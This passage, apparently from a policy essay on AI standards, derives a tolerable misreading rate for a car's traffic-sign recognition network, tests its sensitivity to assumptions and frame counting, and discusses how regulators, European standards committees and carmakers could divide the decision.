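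The system may misread at most 0.19% of signs. On these assumptions, the carmaker's 1% limit is about five times too high and would allow misread signs to cause injuries at 5% of the human rate. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the 0.19% limit, a tester needs about 1,555 images without a failure, instead of the 299 needed for the 1% limit.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

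| Change | Tolerable share of misread signs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19% |
| Half of all misreadings give too high a limit | 0.077% |
| The car sets its own speed and nobody corrects it | 0.019% |
| Misread signs may cause only 0.1% of the human injury rate | 0.019% |
| Only 1 in 100,000 followed misreadings causes an injury | 1.9% |

If h, u and a could each be three times higher or lower than assumed, the answer lies anywhere between 0.007% and 5.2%. To narrow this range, the carmaker can measure h by counting which labels the network confuses, and estimate u by watching drivers in a field trial. The chance of an injury, a, is much harder to measure because such injuries are rare and accident reports seldom record what a dashboard displayed.

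So far, p is a rate per sign, but the network reads images. With 20 frames per sign, the tolerable failure rate per image depends on how the system combines them:

| How the frames behave | Tolerable failure rate per image |
|---|---|
| All 20 frames of a sign succeed or fail together | 0.19% |
| Frames fail independently, and one wrong frame is enough to change the display | about 0.01% |
| Frames fail independently, and the display changes only if at least 11 agree | about 23% |

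The last row assumes that all misread frames give the same wrong number, which is unfavourable to the network. The result is still far too optimistic for real roads, because dirt or snow on a sign affects every frame. But the table shows how a standard that set a pass mark of 1% error per image could be too strict for one design and a hundred times too lax for another.

The derivation leaves out the system's benefit. A driver who missed a sign may slow down because of the display, so a regulator could accept more misreadings if the system prevents more injuries than it causes. The derivation also assumes that misreadings occur at random places. An attacker would choose a sign where a wrong limit is dangerous and drivers are likely to follow it, which makes a, u and h much larger than their averages.

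### Dividing the decision

Different parties seem suited to setting these factors. Deciding how many injuries to tolerate is a value judgement that affects other road users, so a public authority has a better claim to make it than a carmaker. A sector standard could fix the test conditions and the way to count frames, because those need to be the same for everyone. The carmaker would then measure how its own network and drivers behave, and calculate the resulting threshold. The same rule would give a driverless car a much stricter threshold than a dashboard display.

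The general European standard could support this without setting any failure rates. The draft of Part 1 already grades some logging duties by the harm a system could do. If the harm is irreversible, for instance, the developer has to keep logs long enough for somebody to identify it and trace its cause. Part 5 could grade robustness evidence in the same way. It could require a basic test for a shoplifting detector, but confidence bounds, independent attacks and a field trial for a system that can kill. A rule on tolerable risk might fit better in CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), another draft that entered its enquiry in May 2026.

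A public authority can less credibly claim to set the tolerable risk if outsiders can't follow how the committees do the rest of the work. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright keeps standards from being freely available, and committee members do most of their work before any public enquiry. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission requests the standards but doesn't write them.
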